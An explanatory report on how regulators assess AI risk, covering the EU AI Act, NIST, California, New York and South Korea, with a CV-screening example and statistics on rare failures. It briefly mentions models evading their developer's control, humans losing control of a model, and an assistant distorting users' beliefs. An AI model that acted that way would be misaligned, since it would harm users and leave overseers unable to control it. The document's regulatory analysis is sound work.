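# How regulators assess AI risk: qualitative judgement, quantitative methods and auditability

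## What is an AI risk assessment, and what makes AI harms hard to assess?

An AI risk assessment is a judgement of what harm an AI system could cause, how likely that harm is and how bad it would be. The practice comes from product safety, where manufacturers and regulators have long assessed machinery, toys and medical devices in much the same way. The AI Act, the EU's main law on AI, gives it a legal basis there and defines risk in Article 3 as the combination of the probability of a harm and its severity.

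Companies do most of the assessing. Under the EU AI Act, both "providers", which develop AI systems or place them on the market, and "deployers", which use them, have to assess risks that a regulator may later want to check. Gasiola, Cen and Zufall (2026), in *Qualifying and Quantifying Risk Under the EU AI Act*, found no method for calculating risk in the Act's original impact assessment or in the Commission's guidelines since. Assessors therefore have to choose a method, and a company that wants a low rating can choose one that produces it. Gasiola and colleagues call this "risk hacking".

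### What a regulator decides with it

Take a tool that reads CVs and scores job applicants. Somebody has to decide whether the stricter rules cover it. The AI Act lists hiring among its high-risk uses, though for some listed systems the provider may argue that the actual use poses no significant risk, and so escape the label. (The obligations that come with the label will arrive later than planned: Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, which the Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) reproduces, postponed them.)

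If the rules apply, the next decision is how many safeguards the tool needs. Canada's federal government uses a questionnaire to decide this. According to *Overview of Risk Assessment and Management for Intelligent Systems* (Irigoyen, Daza and colleagues, 2026), 51 questions about risk and 34 about mitigation place an automated decision system on one of four levels. The lowest level requires basic documentation, while the highest requires outside peer review and a human who can override the system in real time.

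The risk left after safeguards are in place is called residual risk, and someone must decide whether it is acceptable. That decision is only partly technical, because an assessor can estimate the risk but can't decide for society whether to accept it. ISO/IEC's *Safety aspects* (2014), a guide from two international bodies for people who write product-safety standards, defines tolerable risk as the level that people accept in a given context, based on the current values of society.

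The question may also arise again after release, because the tool, the employers and the applicants all change, and a regulator may then have to order the tool repaired or withdrawn. An assessment is most useful here if someone set a threshold beforehand. *The Singapore Consensus* (Song, Xue and colleagues, 2025), a statement of research priorities from a conference of AI scientists, describes the purpose of risk assessment as ranking risks and finding out whether any crosses a threshold that requires action.

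### Hazard, harm and expected risk

ISO/IEC defines a hazard as a potential source of harm, and harm as injury to people's health or damage to property or the environment. In the CV tool, the hazard is a tendency to mark applicants down for gaps in employment, and the harm is a qualified person missing out on an interview. The ISO/IEC definition excludes this harm because it involves no injury or damage of those kinds. The AI Act includes it by adding fundamental rights, including the right to non-discrimination, to health and safety.

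Severity is how bad the harm is for those who suffer it. ISO/IEC split probability into exposure to the hazard, the occurrence of an event that can cause harm, and the chance of avoiding or limiting the harm. For the CV tool, these would be how many people with career gaps apply, how often the tool scores one of them wrongly, and whether a recruiter checks the rejected applications in time to catch the mistake.

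The simplest way to combine probability and severity is to multiply them for each possible harm and add up the results:

Expected risk = Σ P(E) × s(E)

Here E is one possible outcome, P(E) is its probability, s(E) is its severity, and the sum runs over all possible outcomes. In an example from Gasiola and colleagues, a system has a 30% probability of causing harm with a severity of 1,000 on some scale, and a 70% probability of causing no harm. The expected risk is 0.3 × 1,000 + 0.7 × 0 = 300, which would exceed a regulator's limit of 250. *CENTRY* (2026), a proposal for estimating AI risk continually, also defines AI risk as the expected magnitude of harm.

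The result is an average, so very different risks can produce the same number. A harm of severity 300,000 with a probability of one in a thousand also comes to 300, but few people would find the two systems equally worrying, especially where rights are at stake.

### One finding in three forms

Often nobody has the numbers the formula needs, so assessors write their findings with varying precision. Suppose they find that the CV tool rejects qualified applicants with a career break more often than equally qualified applicants without one. The table shows that finding in the three usual forms, with invented figures.

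| Form | The finding |
|---|---|
| Qualitative | High risk. The tool reads a gap in employment as a sign of weaker experience, many people with gaps have been raising children or caring for relatives, and recruiters seldom open the rejected pile. |
| Semi-quantitative | Probability 4 out of 5 (expect it every month). Severity 3 out of 5 (a lost opportunity that the person can seek elsewhere). Score 12 out of 25, which falls in the "high" band. |
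| Quantitative | About 2,000 qualified applicants a year have had a career break. The tool rejects 8 percentage points more of them than of comparable applicants (95% interval 5 to 11), which costs them 160 interviews (100 to 220). If one interview in ten leads to an offer, they lose 16 job offers a year (10 to 22). |

The semi-quantitative scores in the middle row look like the quantitative values in the bottom row, but they can't be interpreted the same way. According to the *Guide for Conducting Risk Assessments*, which the US standards institute NIST wrote for information security, quantitative values keep their meaning and proportions outside the assessment, while semi-quantitative values don't. For example, sixteen lost job offers are twice as many as eight, and a court or a rival firm would agree on what they are. A score of 12 can't be read as twice a score of 6, and it means little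 to anyone who doesn't have the same scale.

Numbers make it possible to compare the cost of a safeguard with the harm it prevents. But producing them takes expert time, and NIST warns that they lose much of their rigour when they contain hidden subjective judgements. The bottom row includes one subjective judgement openly, the figure of one interview in ten. Changing it to one in five would double the estimated number of lost offers, even though nobody had learned anything new about the tool.

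Piorkowski, Hind and Richards (2022) argue in *Quantitative AI Risk Assessments* that qualitative assessments can catch what a fixed set of tests would miss. Only the qualitative finding records that recruiters seldom open the rejected pile, which testing the model could not have revealed. But experts draw on their own experience, so they can give the same risk significantly different ratings. NIST's simple remedy is to define each rating level with examples and write the reasons next to the rating.

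NIST suggests that a qualitative assessment with a few factors may be appropriate early in a project, when information is vague, and that finer scales make sense once someone has tested the safeguards.

### Three properties that ordinary product testing does not expect

Under the product-safety procedure in ISO/IEC's guide, the assessor first identifies the likely users, the intended use and the foreseeable misuse, then lists the hazards, estimates and evaluates the risk from each, and reduces it until it is tolerable. This works well for an electric kettle, but the procedure is harder to apply to AI systems at three points.

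The probability or severity of an AI system's harms depends on where the system is used, by whom and on whom. Product engineers also allow for the setting (a home is harder to control than a workplace), but they rely on a test bench that can reproduce whatever matters about it. Karvonen and Marks (2025), in *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, show how easily a test of an AI system can leave out something that matters. They asked several large language models, the kind of AI that reads and writes text, whether to interview applicants whose CVs differed only in signals of race or gender. Every prompt included an instruction not to discriminate. With a bare prompt, the models showed almost no bias. When the prompt also included a real company's name and a description of its culture, or an instruction to accept only the top 10% of candidates, interview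 rates differed by up to 12%, in favour of Black over White candidates and women over men. That figure may not last, since Roy, Majumdar and Deb (2026), in *Can AI Judge You?*, found little or no bias by name in the four models they tested. The concern for assessors is that a few lines of ordinary company text could produce bias in a system that had shown none when tested.

AI harms are also probabilistic. A kettle that passes a safety test will pass it again an hour later, so testers can rely on a single pass. A language model usually picks each word by a weighted random draw, so the same CV can get a different score on a second reading. Suppose a tool wrongly rejects 1% of qualified applicants. A tester who tries it on 100 qualified applicants has about a 37% chance (0.99^100) of seeing no errors, yet the same tool would reject about 1,000 out of 100,000. Piorkowski and colleagues recommend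 measuring repeatedly and reporting the average and spread, which makes the test result a rate rather than a pass.

Finally, some AI harms are emergent, meaning that they arise from interaction, scale or new capability. A system can therefore be unsafe even if each part seems safe when tested separately. *Emergent social conventions and collective bias in LLM populations* (2024) reports that AI agents developed a shared bias through repeated interaction, although each had appeared unbiased alone. In the simulations of *Group size effects and collective misalignment in LLM multi-agent systems* (2025), some groups of 24 agents agreed on the word that their members had initially disfavoured. The agents were making a harmless choice between two words, so the experiments show that the mechanism exists but reveal little about how large its effect would be in real use. With CV-screening tools, the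 mechanism could be simpler. An applicant marked down for a career gap by one employer's tool can apply elsewhere, but has few alternatives if most employers in the region use the same model. Testing any single employer's copy would miss this problem.

Researchers disagree about how far emergence undermines risk assessment. *From Linear Risk to Emergent Harm* (2025) argues that risk-based regulation assumes that people can list harms in advance, that causes are stable enough to support predictions, and that controls don't otherwise change the system's behaviour. The last assumption is perhaps the weakest. Once job applicants hear that a CV tool penalises gaps, some will fill theirs with invented freelance work, and the error rates that the assessor measured will no longer hold. *Identifying Harm in Personalized, Generative AI Systems Requires User-Centered Auditing* (2026) adds that when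 a system adapts to its user, one-shot simulated tests can miss severe harms that develop over long use. *An Overview of the Risk-based Model of AI Governance* (2025) makes the strongest claim, that the harms of some systems are "unknown unknowns" whose probability nobody can calculate. That seems too strong for a CV tool, since anyone could name discrimination in advance and an assessor can count how often it happens. The claim is more convincing for a general-purpose system that people use in ways its developer never considered.

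### Repeatable, traceable, reviewable and still wrong

Since so much depends on the assessor's choices, regulators want assessments that other people can check. Three criteria matter here.

An assessment is repeatable if the same method, applied to the same evidence, gives the same result. If a different assessor does the work, the strict term is reproducibility, which IUPAC, the international union of chemists, defines in its glossary entry *reproducibility* as close agreement between independent results from the same method and identical material, but with different operators or laboratories. AI evaluators can fall well short of that. When *AutoScreen-FW* (2026) had three language models judge the same CVs, their final judgements differed on 39% of the CVs. A single model can also give inconsistent results. Roy and colleagues found that when a model compares two CVs, the order in which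 it receives them significantly alters its choice.

Traceability means that a reader can follow each conclusion back to the evidence, assumptions, system version and person behind it. *The Conflict Between Explainable and Accountable Decision-Making Algorithms* (2022) cites the researcher Joshua Kroll's argument that traceability is a critical component of accountability.

Reviewability also requires that someone who did not make the assessment has the records, access and competence to test it. Cobbe, Lee and Singh (2021), in *Reviewable Automated Decision-Making*, took the idea from the review of officials' decisions in administrative law. They want records of the whole decision-making process, including the human steps, because a regulator can learn too little from an explanation of the model alone.

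An assessment is auditable if it meets all three criteria well enough for an auditor to reach a justified opinion. This is possible even if nobody understands the system's inner workings. Verma, Padh and Thelisson (2025) therefore distinguish auditability from transparency and explainability in *Can AI be Auditable?*, though they accept that both help.

None of this guarantees that an assessment is correct. Suppose an assessor gives the CV tool 1,000 pairs of CVs, identical except for names that suggest different races, with a bare prompt that asks whether to interview the candidate. The interview rates match, so the assessor reports a low risk of discrimination. A colleague repeats the test and gets the same rates. Every figure can be traced to a log with the model version and the assessor's name, and an outside auditor has the files, model access and skill to rerun everything. An employer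 then installs the tool with its company description and a top-10% rule, and a gap in interview rates appears, of the kind Karvonen and Marks measured. Both tests had left out the employer's context, so neither could detect the gap. The auditor could have noticed that no prompt mentioned an employer, but nothing in the records pointed to the omission.

The assessment lacked validity, which Song and colleagues define as how well a tool measures what it claims to measure. Researchers who test CV screeners have begun to measure validity separately from consistency. A perfectly consistent screener can still prefer the weaker candidate every time. Castleman (2026), in *Measuring Validity in LLM-based Resume Screening*, found that many models could not consistently pick the CV of the better-qualified candidate. *Competence-Preserving Resume Perturbations Expose Presentation Sensitivity in LLM Screening*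 (2026) uses one figure for how often the stronger candidate of a pair gets the higher score and another for how often the decision flips when only the presentation of the CVs changes.

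## What do laws and official guidance require?

One article of the EU AI Act comes close to requiring the assessor to include the employer's company description. Other parts of the Act require very different kinds of judgement, from checking a product against a list to deciding whether the danger from an advanced AI model is acceptable.

### Lists that lawmakers drew up

Article 5 of the amended AI Act, reproduced in Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), bans some practices outright, such as inferring employees' emotions at work other than for medical or safety reasons. Annex III lists high-risk uses in eight areas, including hiring. Lawmakers made these risk judgements for everyone, so nobody has to estimate how often a CV tool goes wrong to know that it is on the list.

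Some Article 5 bans still require the provider to judge risk. Since 2 December 2026, Article 5 has also banned AI systems that make realistic sexual images of identifiable people without their consent. A general image generator falls under the ban if such images are a "reasonably foreseeable and reproducible outcome" and the system lacks adequate safeguards. Under the recitals of the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which introduced the ban, safeguards are adequate if they match the state of the art and demonstrably prevent such images or "sufficiently reduce" their likelihood. The regulation sets no rate that counts as a sufficient reduction. If testers got past the safeguards in 3 of 10,000 attempts, and users made a million such attempts a day, the system would produce about 300 of these images daily.

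Whether a system is on the Annex III list depends on its intended purpose, meaning the use its provider describes in instructions, advertising and technical documents. A provider might therefore try to avoid the high-risk classification by selling an all-purpose assistant without mentioning hiring. Under the European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026), however, a system presented as broadly applicable would count as high-risk unless its provider consistently excludes the high-risk uses. Excluding hiring in the terms of service would not be enough if the sales material promotes the product for ranking candidates.

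AI in regulated products, such as lifts and medical devices, is also high-risk if it is the product itself or a safety component, and if product law already requires a third party to check the product for health or safety risks. The 2026 amendments made clear that a component used only for convenience or efficiency does not qualify, unless its failure would endanger people.

### The provider's own finding of no significant risk

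Under Article 6(3), a provider can take a listed system out of the high-risk category by finding that it poses no significant risk of harm to health, safety or fundamental rights. The system must also meet at least one of four conditions:

- it performs a narrow procedural task;
- it improves the result of work that a person has already completed;
- it detects patterns in past decisions, and does not replace or influence the earlier human assessment without proper human review;
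- it prepares the ground for an assessment that someone else will make.

The law firm Freshfields cites turning unstructured data into structured data as an example of a narrow procedural task, so a program that only copies job titles and dates from CVs into a table could be exempt. A tool that scores the applicants almost certainly could not, because a listed system that profiles people is always high-risk, and EU data protection law counts automated evaluation of someone's performance at work as profiling. Data Protection Report's *Is my use case a high-risk AI system?* (2026) explains that the draft guidelines interpret the four conditions for exemption narrowly and would not exempt a system just because a recruiter must approve each rejection.

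The Act doesn't specify how large a risk must be to count as "significant" or how to measure it. The provider writes the assessment itself before the system goes on the market, registers the system in an EU database, and gives the assessment to a national authority on request. This assessment seems especially vulnerable to the "risk hacking" that Gasiola and colleagues describe, because a provider that finds no significant risk avoids most of the later duties. Under the 2026 amendments, providers no longer have to register a short summary of their grounds, so outsiders can see less.

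The Commission's guidelines were due by 2 February 2026. According to William Fry's *EU Publishes Draft Guidelines on Classification of High-Risk AI Systems* (2026), the Commission consulted on a draft from 19 May to 23 June. It does not appear to have published a final version by early December. The final version will not be binding, because only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively.

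### How the Commission may change the list

The Commission can add a use to Annex III if the use falls within one of the eight areas already listed there and poses a risk at least as great as that of the existing uses. Because this test is comparative, the Commission does not have to put an absolute figure on either risk. Article 7 sets out eleven criteria for the assessment, including how widely people use the system, whether it has already caused harm, whether the people affected can opt out, and how easily someone can reverse the outcome.

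Article 7 does not assign weights to its criteria. Suppose the Commission compares a tool that causes small, correctable losses to millions of people with one that does lasting damage to a few hundred. Two careful officials could rank them differently and both justify their ranking under Article 7. One criterion is the system's benefit, which is not part of the Act's definition of risk. A very useful system could therefore stay off the high-risk list even though it is as dangerous as one already on it.

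### Risk management until the remaining risk is acceptable

Article 9 of the EU AI Act requires the provider of a high-risk AI system to run a risk management process throughout the system's life. The provider identifies known and foreseeable risks, then estimates and evaluates them for both intended use and foreseeable misuse. It adds what it learns from monitoring after release and takes measures against the risks. It must remove or reduce risks through design where technically feasible, and control the others. The residual risk must be acceptable, both for each hazard and for the system as a whole.

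This article comes closest to requiring the test that was missing from the CV example. The Act's definition of intended purpose includes "the specific context and conditions of use". For a tool sold to employers, that arguably covers company descriptions and top-10% rules, so a provider that tested only with a bare prompt would struggle to show that it had estimated the right risk.

Article 9 also contains the Act's clearest quantitative requirement. Providers must test against "prior defined metrics and probabilistic thresholds" that suit the intended purpose. For example, a provider might decide in advance that interview rates for women and men must differ by less than 2 percentage points, with 95% confidence. If the tool recommends about 20% of applicants and has no real gap, the provider would need roughly 3,100 CVs from each group to get a narrow enough confidence interval. But this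 threshold applies to the tool's behaviour, which only partly determines the probability of harm.

The article covers only risks that the provider can reasonably reduce through the system's design or by giving adequate technical information. That probably leaves out some emergent harms, such as those that arise when most employers in a region rely on one model, because a single provider of a CV tool can do little to reduce them.

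A draft European standard, *AI Risk Management* (2026), from the standards bodies CEN and CENELEC, is supposed to supply more detail. It builds on product-safety practice and has a clause on estimating risk. It requires providers to set objective criteria for acceptable risk but does not specify acceptable levels. ISO/IEC's guide ties tolerable risk to society's current values, whereas under the draft, the company selling the product would write the criteria. The draft still requires criteria that an outsider could hold the company to, and it has annexes on fundamental rights and on the evidence behind the criteria.

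The draft went out for comment in May 2026. The German edition, DIN's *AI Risk Management* (2026), remained open for public comment until 11 November. CEN and CENELEC announced an exceptional measure for AI standards in their *Update on CEN and CENELEC’s Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* (2025). It allows them to skip the formal vote after a positive consultation and leave the comments for the next version. If they use it here, the first edition could appear with known objections unresolved. This matters because a provider that follows a harmonised standard is presumed to comply with the law once the Commission has published the standard's reference in the EU's Official Journal.

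### The deployer's assessment of fundamental rights

Article 27 requires some deployers to make their own assessment before they first use a high-risk system. It applies to public bodies, private companies that provide public services, and firms that use AI for credit scoring or for pricing life and health insurance. A public hospital that screens nurses' applications with the CV tool would have to make an assessment, but an ordinary private employer would not, even though it is the employer who adds the company description and the top-10% rule.

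The deployer describes how it will use the system, for how long and how often, who is likely to be affected, what specific risks of harm they face, how people will oversee the system, and what will happen if something goes wrong. This description can be entirely qualitative. The deployer then sends the results to the authority. The AI Office, the part of the Commission that oversees the Act, must produce a questionnaire for these assessments. In similar cases, deployers may reuse earlier assessments, including the provider's, which saves work but could repeat the provider's omissions.

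### When the duties start

None of the high-risk duties applies yet. The 2026 regulation postponed them by 16 months for the uses in Annex III and by 12 months for AI in regulated products. The European Union gave two main reasons: standards and guidance were late, and national authorities were being set up slowly.

| Date | What applies from then |
|---|---|
| 2 February 2025 | The original bans in Article 5 |
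| 2 August 2025 | Duties for general-purpose AI models |
| 2 December 2026 | Bans on AI systems that make non-consensual sexual images or child sexual abuse material |
| 2 December 2027 | High-risk duties for Annex III uses, including hiring |
| 2 August 2028 | High-risk duties for AI in regulated products |

If a system is on the market before the starting date for its high-risk duties, those duties apply only after a significant change in its design. Providers and deployers of systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 in any case. A private employer could therefore buy a CV tool in 2029 that has never had an Article 9 assessment, as long as the provider launched it before December 2027 and has not significantly changed its design. Providers update AI software often, so the scope of this exemption will depend on which updates count as significant.

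### Training compute as a stand-in for risk

The Act has separate rules for general-purpose AI models, which can perform many different tasks. The strictest apply to models with "systemic risk", which roughly means a risk of large-scale harm to the public from the most advanced capabilities. Article 51 presumes that a model has such capabilities if its training took more than 10^25 floating-point operations, the basic arithmetic steps a computer performs.

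A common rule of thumb estimates the training compute of a language model as:

Training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × tokens

Parameters are the adjustable numbers inside the model, and tokens are the pieces of text it learns from. Training a model with 200 billion parameters on 10 trillion tokens takes about 1.2 × 10^25 operations, which is above the threshold. Halving the amount of text would reduce this to 6 × 10^24, which is below it.

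A developer can work out this figure before training begins, and two people with the same records should get nearly the same answer, which makes it one of the most repeatable measures in AI regulation. But it measures only the computation used in training, not the probability or severity of harm. The smaller model in the example could be more dangerous if its developer chose better training data or released it with weaker safeguards. Article 51 partly addresses this by requiring the Commission to adjust the threshold when necessary, for instance as algorithms improve.

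The threshold works best for deciding which models need a closer look, and the Act mostly uses it that way. A provider must notify the Commission within two weeks of its model meeting the threshold, or of learning that it will. The provider may argue that its model is an exception and poses no systemic risk, but the Commission may reject the argument. The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold, using separate criteria in an annex.

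Article 55 requires the provider to evaluate the model with state-of-the-art methods, including adversarial testing, in which testers try to make the model misbehave. The provider must also assess and reduce systemic risks at EU level, but the article does not specify how to estimate them.

### What the Code of Practice adds

The Commission published the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice in July 2025. Independent experts drafted it, and signing is voluntary. Providers can rely on it to show that they comply, although under the recitals of the 2026 regulation such codes have limited legal effect and create no presumption of conformity.

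Signatories begin with scenarios for each systemic risk they have identified, such as how a person with little training might use a model to make a biological weapon. Measure 3.3 requires them to develop these scenarios into risk models, using at least state-of-the-art methods. Under Measure 3.4 they estimate the probability and severity of the harm in quantitative, semi-quantitative or qualitative terms. The Code's examples range from a single word, such as "moderate" or "critical", to a matrix that combines a percentage range with a range of damage in euros.

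Because companies may describe risk in either words or numbers, their reports can be hard to compare. If one company reports a "moderate" risk and another reports a 1–5% chance of damage between €100 million and €1 billion, the AI Office could not tell which model is more dangerous. The case for allowing words is that for some risks, such as humans losing control of a model, a company may have no sound basis for a percentage, and an invented one would look more reliable than it is.

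The Code is stricter about how signatories decide whether a risk is acceptable. Measure 4.1 requires them to define measurable tiers of systemic risk in advance. The tiers must be based on what the model can do, though signatories may add other metrics, including risk estimates. At least one tier must be above what the model has reached. Signatories must then explain how they use the tiers to decide whether a risk is acceptable, and include a safety margin for uncertainty in the evidence. If the risk is unacceptable, Measure 4.2 requires them to act, for example by adding safeguards or by restricting or withdrawing the model, and then repeat the assessment.

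A tier of this kind is easier to check than a probability. An evaluator can test whether a model gives a novice useful help with a weapon, but nobody can directly observe the annual chance that someone will use that help. The company still decides where each tier begins and how large the safety margin should be. The Code also requires signatories to assign responsibility for risk inside the company. The European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026) describes four roles (oversight, ownership, support and monitoring, and assurance) and offers a checklist for assigning them. That should help an outsider identify who is responsible for a judgement, though it does not affect the choice of estimation method.

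### Other countries

NIST's *AI Risk Management Framework* (2023) is voluntary and applies to any organisation and any kind of AI. Its four functions are govern, map, measure and manage. During mapping, an organisation records the likelihood and magnitude of each impact it has identified. Measurement can be quantitative, qualitative or mixed, and the framework explicitly does not prescribe how much risk to tolerate. It also calls for organisations to document the risks they will not or cannot measure, which helps readers avoid mistaking a gap in the testing for a finding of safety.

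California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will materially contribute to death or serious injury for more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage. The harm must come from a single incident of a specified kind, such as a model giving expert-level help with a weapon of mass destruction or evading its developer's control. A frontier model is one trained with more than 10^26 operations, ten times the EU's threshold.

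The definition is precise about severity but doesn't specify a probability, so "foreseeable and material" could mean one chance in ten or one in ten thousand. The single-incident rule also excludes harms that build up slowly. A model that contributed to a thousand deaths in a thousand separate conversations would not meet the definition, and neither would a CV tool that discriminated against a million applicants. Developers with annual revenue above $500 million must publish a framework that explains how they set and assess thresholds for dangerous capabilities, but they choose the thresholds and the method themselves.

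New York's RAISE Act contained a stronger rule when legislators passed it in June 2025. It would have barred large developers from releasing a model that created an "unreasonable risk" of critical harm, meaning at least 100 deaths or serious injuries or at least $1 billion in damage. This would have given a regulator a standard to enforce, although a court would have had to decide what "unreasonable" meant. The governor signed the Act that December after agreeing on amendments that brought it closer to California's law. Like that law, it relies on developers' published frameworks. It takes effect in January 2027.

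South Korea's AI Basic Act, in force since January 2026, has a similar structure to the EU's law. It lists areas of "high-impact" AI, including hiring, and operators must check in advance whether their system falls into one of them. If they are unsure, they can ask the science ministry for confirmation before launch. Operators of the most advanced systems, defined partly by a compute threshold of 10^26 operations, must identify, assess and reduce risks throughout the system's life and send the results to the ministry. The Act does not name a method for estimating risk, but it directs the ministry to specify how operators should carry out these duties. This gives the Korean government more direct control over the method than regulators have under the two American state laws.

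| Instrument | Decision | Form of assessment required | Who chooses the method |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Act, Article 5 and Annex III | Is the use banned or listed as high-risk? | Comparison with a legal description, sometimes with a judgement of likelihood | Lawmakers |
| AI Act, Article 6(3) | Can a listed system escape the high-risk label? | Documented reasons, in any form | Provider |
| AI Act, Article 7 | Should the list change? | Comparison using eleven unweighted criteria | Commission, within the criteria |
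| AI Act, Article 9 | Is the residual risk acceptable? | Estimate in any form, plus tests against thresholds set in advance | Provider, with a standard in preparation |
| AI Act, Article 27 | What could this use do to people's rights? | Description in words | Deployer, using the AI Office's questionnaire |
| AI Act, Article 51 | Is a model presumed to have high-impact capabilities? | Count of training operations | Lawmakers, with updates by the Commission |
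| AI Act, Article 55, and Code of Practice | Is the systemic risk acceptable? | Estimate in words, bands or numbers, plus measurable tiers | Provider |
| NIST framework | Which risks need action? | Quantitative, qualitative or mixed | Organisation |
| California, SB 53 | Could a model pose a catastrophic risk? | Capability thresholds in a published framework | Developer |
| New York, RAISE Act | Much the same as in California | Published framework | Developer |
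| South Korea, AI Basic Act | Is a system high-impact, and are its risks under control? | Advance check; risk assessment for the most advanced systems | Operator, under ministry rules |

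## What does the probability of harm mean for an AI system?

The AI Act defines risk partly by the probability of harm, but it does not specify whether that means harm in one conversation, harm to one user, or harm to anyone within a year. For a widely used system, harm can be very unlikely in any one conversation but almost certain to happen to someone within a year.

### One rate, several probabilities

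Suppose a medical chatbot causes serious harm in one conversation in a million. In a year, 200,000 people use it 500 times each, which makes 100 million conversations. If every conversation carries the same independent risk p, the chance of at least one harm in n conversations is:

P(at least one harm) = 1 − (1 − p)^n

| Event | Probability |
|---|---|
| A given conversation causes harm | 1 in 1,000,000 |
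| A given user suffers harm during the year | about 1 in 2,000 |
| The chatbot harms at least one person on a given day | about 24% |
| The chatbot harms at least one person during the year | almost 100% |

The chance of a year without any harm is about 4 in 10^44. A probability of harm this close to 100% isn't useful for comparisons, because a chatbot ten times as dangerous would also be almost certain to harm someone within the year. The expected number of harms, p × n, is still useful because it is 100 a year for this chatbot and 1,000 for the more dangerous one.

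Companies already have to choose between counting users and counting messages when they publish safety figures. OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) estimated that 0.07% of weekly users and 0.01% of messages showed possible signs of psychosis or mania. The Decoder's *OpenAI tightens ChatGPT safeguards for mental health conversations* converted the user figure into about 560,000 people a week. These people may have been unwell before they opened ChatGPT, so neither percentage is a probability that it harmed anyone. For suicide, OpenAI gave 0.15% of users and 0.05% of messages, but the user figure covered explicit signs of planning or intent, while the message figure also included implicit signs.

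The definition of a failure can matter as much as the unit. *Evaluating LLM Safety Under Repeated Inference via Accelerated Prompt Stress Testing* (2026) multiplies a measured failure rate by the expected number of queries, using three definitions of failure. The strict one counts only harmful answers, the medium one adds other failures to refuse, and the broad one also adds gibberish. About 14% of outputs from one model, Gemma, were failures to refuse, and about 6% of outputs from another, GPT-OSS, were gibberish. Over a million such queries, the strict definition would leave out roughly 140,000 outputs from Gemma and 60,000 from GPT-OSS.

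Real conversations don't all carry the same risk. Suppose that one conversation in 10,000 is about drug doses, that 1% of those cause harm, and that no other conversations do. The average risk is still one in a million and the expected total is still 100 harms a year, but anyone who asks about a dose faces a risk of one in a hundred. Averages over real traffic can hide such differences. *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) analysed 1.5 million conversations with the AI assistant Claude for signs that it could distort users' beliefs, values or actions. Severe potential for distorted beliefs appeared in fewer than one conversation in a thousand, but such problems were substantially more common in conversations about relationships and lifestyle.

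### What a clean test record can establish

If a system fails with probability p and the tests are independent, the chance that it passes n tests in a row is (1 − p)^n. An assessor who has seen no failures can ask how high p could be before such a clean record became implausible. The usual cut-off is 5%:

(1 − p)^n = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n

*Statistical design considerations for pilot studies transitioning therapies* derives the exact version for small medical trials. The 3 comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is almost exactly −3. The result is a 95% upper bound, meaning that at any higher failure rate, the tests would have produced at least one failure more than 95% of the time.

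To support a claim that the probability of harm is below one in a million, a provider needs about three million tests with no harmful result. A thousand such tests support only an upper bound of 0.3%, which would allow up to 300,000 harms over 100 million conversations. According to *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025), test sets typically contain hundreds to thousands of queries, while models in use process billions a day.

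Requiring three million tests without a failure could reject a chatbot even if its provider's claim were true. A chatbot whose true failure rate is exactly one in a million has only a 5% chance of passing them all. To have a 90% chance, its true rate would have to be about one in 28 million. A plan that allows one failure needs about 4.7 million tests to support the same claim.

Drug regulators have long used the 3/n rule, and their experience also shows that a trial with no cases can miss a large increase in a rare harm. *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals* gives the example of a drug tested on 6,000 patients for six months each, or 3,000 person-years, without a case of liver failure. The rule gives an upper bound of one case per 1,000 person-years. If liver failure normally occurs once per 100,000 person-years, the trial has ruled out only a rate more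 than 100 times the normal one, so a drug that multiplied the risk by 50 could still produce no cases.

The rule also works only if the tests resemble real use. Even three million tests of the CV tool with a bare prompt would not show how it behaves when the prompt includes an employer's company description. OpenAI tests its models on difficult cases, and an updated version of GPT-5 met the company's standards in 91% of more than 1,000 difficult conversations about self-harm and suicide. OpenAI warns that error rates on such tests do not represent average traffic. Applying the remaining 9% to all of ChatGPT's conversations would greatly overestimate the number of failures, while testing only easy questions would underestimate it.

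The tester must also recognise every failure, which is difficult when the misbehaviour is new, because a single odd conversation among thousands is easy to overlook. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (2026) therefore assumes that auditors will reliably notice a new type of misbehaviour only if it appears at least ten times in the sample. If auditors want 95% confidence that they have missed none of up to ten new types, this assumption raises the bound from 3/n to about 20/n. A sample of 100,000 simulated conversations could then rule out only types that occur in more than about one in 5,000 conversations.

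Because direct testing is demanding, researchers have tried to extrapolate from smaller tests. Jones and colleagues estimated the probability that each test query would draw out a harmful answer. They then took the ten highest values, fitted a line relating them (after a transformation) to how rarely such queries occur, and extended the line to the number of queries expected in use. When they used 900 queries to forecast the risk at 90,000, 86% of their forecasts about misuse were within a factor of ten of the true value. *Amplify, Locate, Estimate (ALE) on Rare-Failure Rates of Fine-Tuned LLMs* (2026) reports estimates within a factor of three for 30 of 35 targets. The model failures it covered were ones that a fixed rule can count, such as code that compares two security tokens with a plain equality check.

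These methods can warn a developer early, but an error of a factor of ten is large for a regulator. With a forecast of 100 harms a year, the true number could be anywhere from 10 to 1,000. Jones and colleagues also assume that test queries and real queries come from the same distribution, so their method does not solve the problem of unrepresentative tests.

### Zero failures, several estimates

An assessor who reports a single best estimate instead of an upper bound faces a different difficulty. On a frequentist view, which treats probability as how often something happens, the natural estimate is failures divided by tests. After 1,000 clean tests, that is zero. A Bayesian assessor starts with a prior, a distribution that describes what they believed about the failure rate before testing, and updates it with the results. For a common family of priors with parameters a and b, the average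 estimate after n clean tests is:

Estimated failure rate = a / (a + b + n)

With a = b = 1, the prior is flat, meaning every rate from 0 to 100% is treated as equally likely at the start. After 1,000 clean tests, the estimate is one in 1,002. An assessor who knows similar chatbots well might choose a = 1 and b = 99,999, for an initial estimate of one in 100,000, which the same tests would barely change.

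| Estimate after 1,000 clean tests | Failure rate | Harms in 100 million conversations |
|---|---|---|
| Frequentist best estimate | 0 | 0 |
| Bayesian average, informed prior | 1 in 101,000 | about 990 |
| Bayesian average, flat prior | 1 in 1,002 | about 100,000 |
| Frequentist 95% upper bound | about 1 in 330 | about 300,000 |

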